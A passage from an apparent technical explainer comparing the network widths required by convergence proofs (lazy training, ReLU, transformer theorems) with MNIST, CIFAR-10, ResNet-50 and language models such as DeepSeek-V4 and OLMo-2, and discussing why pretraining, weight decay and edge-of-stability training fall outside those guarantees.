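where μₛ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel at that step and M limits how fast the gradient changes near the path. Every μₛ is positive, but nothing keeps them away from zero. If step s lowered the loss by a fraction 1/(s + 1)², for example, every step would make progress, but the loss would never fall below half of its starting value. The proofs for lazy training use their large widths to exclude exactly this.

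A small gradient doesn't guarantee a small loss either. When the gradient has length ε, the theorem's inequality limits the loss to nε²/(2μₛ). For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.5 if μₛ is 1, but 500 if μₛ is 0.001.

Wang also shows that outside a set of volume zero, every stationary point is a global minimum that fits the training data exactly. This doesn't guarantee that training succeeds, because the bad stationary points can all lie inside that set, and gradient descent may approach them from outside. For example, when the network w₂w₁ starts at (1, −1), it moves toward a saddle, and it stays outside the set until it reaches the saddle because its kernel is positive until then. Almost every other starting point in that example avoids the saddle, but Wang's theorem doesn't establish this for larger networks.

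In return, the allowed step size can be much larger than in lazy training. With Xavier initialization and some further assumptions, its scale depends on the depth and on the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, so widening a single block doesn't reduce it. Those assumptions also keep ε from being arbitrarily small, so the theorem can't guarantee that training gets arbitrarily close to a stationary point.

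## The required widths beside the sizes of real models

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, in ten classes. For these data, the required widths range from 77 to about 5 × 10¹¹⁴ neurons. The next table leaves out constants, logarithms, the depth of the nonlinear networks and all factors that depend on the data, such as κ and λ₀. The linear networks have ten layers and whitened inputs.

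| Network | Main term | Width for MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian start | L·r·d_out | 78,400 |
| Linear, orthogonal start | r·d_out | 7,840 |
| Two-layer, linear approximation | n/d | 77 |
| Deep, smooth activation, special start | √n | 245 |
| Two-layer, smooth activation, both layers trained | n^(5/3)/d | 117,000 |
| Two-layer, smooth activation, first layer trained | n²/d | 4.6 million |
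| Deep, smooth activation, one wide layer | n² | 3.6 billion |
| Two-layer ReLU, first layer trained | n⁶ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Deep ReLU | n²⁴ | 5 × 10¹¹⁴ |

A network of width n⁶ would have more neurons than a human body has atoms. Ten times as many images would multiply n⁶ by a million but leave the two widths required for linear networks unchanged.

The two smallest widths come with strong conditions. The proof for a width of 77 assumes that the inputs are random, only the first layer is trained, and the output is multiplied by a large number. The proof for a width of 245 requires specially chosen starting weights, and 245 leaves out logarithmic factors that would raise it to about 3.6 million.

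### What the missing factors do

The linear bounds can be much larger if the data isn't whitened. The average MNIST pixel has a brightness of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the largest eigenvalue of the raw data's Gram matrix is at least 60,000 × 784 × 0.13², or about 800,000. A pixel near the edge that is lit in only one image can add an eigenvalue below 1. If κ is 800,000, the factor κ³ raises the Gaussian width from 78,400 to 4 × 10²². The orthogonal bound contains only κ², but it would still be above 6 × 10¹².

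The factor 1 + ‖Φ‖² depends on how the inputs are scaled. If the whitened inputs have a mean square of 1 in every direction, and the labels are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, then ‖Φ‖² can't exceed the largest class's share of the images, which is about 11%, so the factor hardly matters. If we instead scale the same inputs to a typical length of 1, the limit on ‖Φ‖² is 784 times higher, and the factor could be as large as 89.

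The proof's constants are also large. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with 16 inputs, they raised the width required for orthogonal initialization by a factor of about 850. The same factor would raise a width of 7,840 to almost 7 million.

For ReLU networks, the n⁶ bound also includes a factor of 1/λ₀⁴. If any two of the 60,000 images are 10 degrees apart, λ₀ is at most 0.035, and the required width rises to at least 3 × 10³⁴.

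Most of the nonlinear theorems are for networks with one output. A network with ten outputs has 600,000 numbers to fit, so counting weights gives a minimum width of 600,000/(784 + 10), or 756, compared with 77 for one output.

The width required by Ji and Telgarsky's classification theorem does not grow as a power of n, but even with the largest possible margin and ε = δ = 0.01, it is about 2.3 billion neurons for telling odd digits from even ones.

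### Widths that practitioners use

ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier, often trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. Its layers have between 64 and 2,048 channels. A channel is only roughly comparable to a neuron, because the network applies the channel's single set of weights at many positions in the image. If we count each position as a separate neuron, the first layer has about 800,000 neurons, but they share 64 sets of weights. By either count, the network is far narrower than n⁶, which is about 4 × 10³⁶ for ImageNet.

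For a language model, the closest equivalent of width is the hidden size, the number of entries in the vector that represents each token (a word or part of a word). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the open-weight DeepSeek models below. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives the sizes of OLMo-2, a smaller model from 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Layers | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
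|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 570 |

The hidden size understates the width of the DeepSeek models, which are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small feedforward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a layer has 385 experts, each with an inner width of 3,072, for a total of about 1.2 million neurons. Each token passes through seven experts, or about 21,500 neurons.

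If each predicted token is one example, n is 33 trillion for this model. Even √n, the smallest power of n in the table, is 5.7 million, and n⁶ is about 10⁸¹. For MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of digits, the n² bound would require a first layer with 2.8 trillion weights, more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro has in total.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor to V4-Flash. The model has 40 layers and 552 billion weights in its main network. It was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or about 82 per weight, a lower ratio than V4-Flash's.

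### How much width random labels need

The guarantees for nonlinear networks usually allow arbitrary labels, so the fairest test is to train networks on random ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with random labels. A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons each matched every label, and one with a single hidden layer of 512 matched more than 99%.

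The cropped images have 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, which makes 2,352 inputs. The counting argument requires at least 212 neurons to fit ten numbers for each image, so a width of 512 is only 2.4 times this minimum. The n⁶ bound for the same data is a width of about 2 × 10²⁸.

The comparison isn't exact, because matching a class label only requires the correct output to be the largest. The theorems that assume a margin are closer to this setting, but they don't explain the result either. For 50,000 examples with random labels in two classes, the margin γ is typically at most about 0.01, so the factor 1/γ⁸ in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem is at least about 10¹⁶.

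More recent measurements cover transformers, the architecture of current language models. In *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers*, Wu, Chrysos and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers of widths 10, 100, 1,000 and 4,000 on 100 random inputs, each with a random number as its label. After 400 steps of gradient descent, all but the narrowest network were converging at a linear rate. Their theorem for this network requires a width of order n³, which is a million for 100 inputs.

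The network of width 10 had about 3,000 weights for its 100 labels, so a shortage of weights doesn't explain its failure. Every run used the same step size and stopped after 400 steps, so the network may have been stuck or just training slowly. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's two-layer networks did fit their data once the weights outnumbered the examples by a constant factor. Counting weights therefore seems to give a good first estimate of the width needed, but having enough weights isn't sufficient for every architecture.

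### Why language-model pretraining falls outside the theorems

The guarantees don't apply to the pretraining of a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. The gap between the model's width and the required widths is only one of the reasons.

#### The data

A guarantee for arbitrary labels is impossible at this scale. DeepSeek-V4 models choose among about 128,000 tokens, so each random token carries about 17 bits of information. A random text of 33 trillion tokens would contain 560 trillion bits, but 1.6 trillion weights can store only 51 trillion, even at 32 bits per weight, so no training method could make the model reproduce the text. A guarantee for pretraining would have to rely on the regularities of real language, much as the classification theorems rely on a margin.

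The training loss can't reach zero on real text either, because two documents may begin with the same words and continue differently, which gives identical inputs with different labels. If two continuations are equally common, the best prediction gives each a probability of ½ and has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Most of the nonlinear theorems exclude this case by assuming that no two inputs are parallel.

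Language models also see most of their data only once or a few times. The main stage of OLMo-2's pretraining was a single pass over about 4 trillion tokens, whereas the theorems usually describe repeated steps on the same examples. For MNIST, the two-layer ReLU theorem guarantees a small loss only after at least 14 billion steps, each using all 60,000 images. In a single pass, every batch is new, so the training loss is close to a test loss, which a training guarantee doesn't cover.

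#### The loss and the optimiser

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and which extends the logistic loss to many classes. Tsipory and colleagues point out that without weight decay, the weights have to grow without limit to minimise this loss, and the tangent kernel drifts away from its starting value. The proofs for the squared loss rely on the weights stopping after they move a short distance.

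Those proofs also need the steps to shrink with the gradient, so that their total length stays finite. DeepSeek trained most of V4's weights with Muon, an optimiser that turns the averaged gradient of each weight matrix into a nearly orthogonal matrix and rescales it to a fixed size. For the remaining weights it used AdamW, which divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Both methods can take a large step even when the gradient is small.

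DeepSeek's published settings let us estimate how much of the random start survives. With at most 94.4 million tokens per batch, V4-Pro needed at least 350,000 steps. The peak learning rate was 0.0002 and the weight decay 0.1, so each step also shrank the weights by a fraction of 0.00002. Over 350,000 steps, this multiplies the contribution of the starting weights by e⁻⁷, or about 0.001. (The learning rate falls near the end of training, so the true factor may be somewhat larger.)

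The final weights therefore come almost entirely from the updates, the opposite of lazy training. Tsipory and colleagues' theorem allows weight decay only when added noise balances it, and DeepSeek adds no such noise.

#### Steps at the edge of stability

Practical step sizes are also too large for the proofs. Near a minimum, the loss along the most curved direction is approximately ½hz², where z is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian). A gradient step of size η multiplies z by 1 − ηh, so the steps are stable only if h is below 2/η. For η = 0.03, this limit is about 67. If h is 50, each step multiplies z by −0.5 and the network approaches the minimum. If h is 80, the factor is −1.4 and each step overshoots by more than the last.

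In the proofs, η is small enough to stay below this limit throughout training. This is easy in lazy training because the kernel, and therefore the curvature, barely changes. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that ordinary networks behave differently. They computed every gradient from all the data, as in the theorems, and the curvature kept rising until it reached about 2/η, then stayed close to that value. The loss rose on some steps but decreased over longer periods.

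A smaller step size doesn't necessarily avoid this, because it also raises the limit that the curvature can reach. A proof by induction that requires the loss to fall by a fixed factor at every step doesn't apply to such a run, even though the run succeeds.

For MNIST, the two-layer ReLU theorem allows a step size of order λ₀/n², or about 10⁻¹⁰, when the loss is summed over all images. This corresponds to about 0.000008 when the loss is averaged, as is usual in practice. Wu and colleagues trained a small image transformer on MNIST with a step size of 0.1, about 12,000 times larger. This comparison is only rough because the two networks differ.

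Tsipory and colleagues suggest that large steps, together with finite width, may help to explain why practical networks learn features instead of training lazily.

### Guarantees for transformers

A transformer's attention layer computes a query vector and a key vector, each with m entries, for every position. It takes the inner products of queries and keys, then uses the softmax function to turn these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which it uses to compute averages. Each weight depends on every position, so proofs for ordinary activation functions don't carry over directly.

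Wu and colleagues study one attention layer followed by a ReLU, an average over positions and a linear output. All the trained weights start from the usual Gaussian distributions. They prove that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to zero squared loss at a linear rate if the width is of order n³, up to logarithmic factors. The proof also requires the inputs to be sufficiently dissimilar and the positions within each input to be linearly independent. For MNIST, the width would be about 2 × 10¹⁴.

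As in Nguyen's proof for ReLU networks, the features just before the output must keep their full rank, which takes at least n neurons.

The paper's abstract states a quadratic requirement, and later work repeats it, but the n² result applies when the attention scores are divided by m. Transformers normally divide them by √m, which keeps the scores at a moderate size. Dividing by m lowers the requirement to n², or to n with a different choice of starting weights, but it makes attention almost useless at large widths. With m = 10,000, typical starting scores are about 0.01, so the attention weights differ by only about 1% and the layer computes nearly a plain average.

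Wu and colleagues varied the width of the queries, keys and values from 16 to 16,384 in experiments on MNIST. At width 16, the two scalings performed about equally well. At larger widths, dividing by m slowed training, and at 16,384 it made training extremely slow, even though this scaling has the smaller width requirement.

A second experiment, again dividing the scores by m, used inputs of 100 numbers arranged either as one position with 100 entries or as 100 positions with one entry each. The first arrangement trained about as well as an ordinary two-layer network, but the second failed. In the second arrangement, the plain average reduces the 100 numbers to one, and ReLU features of a single number have rank at most 2, so they can't fit many arbitrary labels.

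*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves that gradient descent converges at a linear rate for a single-layer transformer with suitable starting weights. The speed depends mainly on the smallest and largest singular values of the attention layer's output, which play a similar role to κ in linear networks. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can make the attention layer's output better conditioned.

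#### Width that grows with log n

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers*, replace the power of n with a logarithm. Their network has one layer with m attention heads, each followed by a single neuron, so m is both the number of heads and the width. After τ steps, the squared loss at the average of the weights so far is at most of order

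D²/√τ + √(D·log(n/δ)/m) + √(D³/m),

where D is d + log(m/δ′), d is the number of entries per token, and δ and δ′ are failure probabilities. The three terms measure unfinished training, the error in representing the target with m random heads, and the network's departure from its linear approximation.

As in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, the proof compares the weights with a good reference point near their starting values, so it doesn't need the tangent kernel to be invertible. The labels must come from a function that the infinitely wide linear approximation can represent with bounded changes to its weights. This excludes random labels unless the bound grows with n. If a training step takes the weights outside a small region around their starting values, the algorithm moves them back into it.

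The required width depends only weakly on n, but other factors make it large. For tokens with only 8 entries and a target loss of 0.01, the last term requires about 300 million heads, even ignoring constant factors. The number of steps grows as D⁴ divided by the square of the target loss.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text, which matters for models that read up to a million tokens at once. Attention weights add up to 1, so the output of attention is a weighted average of the token vectors, and its norm can't exceed the largest norm among them. The gradient with respect to the attention weights contains a covariance matrix of the token vectors, which is bounded for the same reason.

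Arda and colleagues tested the theorem on 5,000 sequences of 16 tokens, with labels from a suitable target function. Using between 8 and 256 heads, they found that the lowest training loss fell roughly as 1/√m, as predicted. Each head has 73 weights, so the networks with up to 64 heads had fewer weights than examples. Their loss could still fall because the labels followed a rule that the network could approximate. Fitting such labels is closer to language modelling than fitting random ones, although real text doesn't come from a known target function.

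#### Several layers

These theorems all cover a single layer. Wang's theorem on convergence to a small gradient covers transformers with many layers, if the last feedforward block has more than nd neurons. If each training token counts as one example and d is the hidden size, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need more than 2 × 10¹⁷ neurons in that block, but it has 1.2 million.

The theorem also requires every part of the network to be analytic, so it wouldn't cover DeepSeek-V4 even if the model were wide enough. DeepSeek-V4 sends each token to the experts with the highest scores, and many of its attention layers use only the highest-scoring parts of the text. When a small change in the weights alters the ranking, the output can jump, which can't happen with an analytic function because it is continuous.
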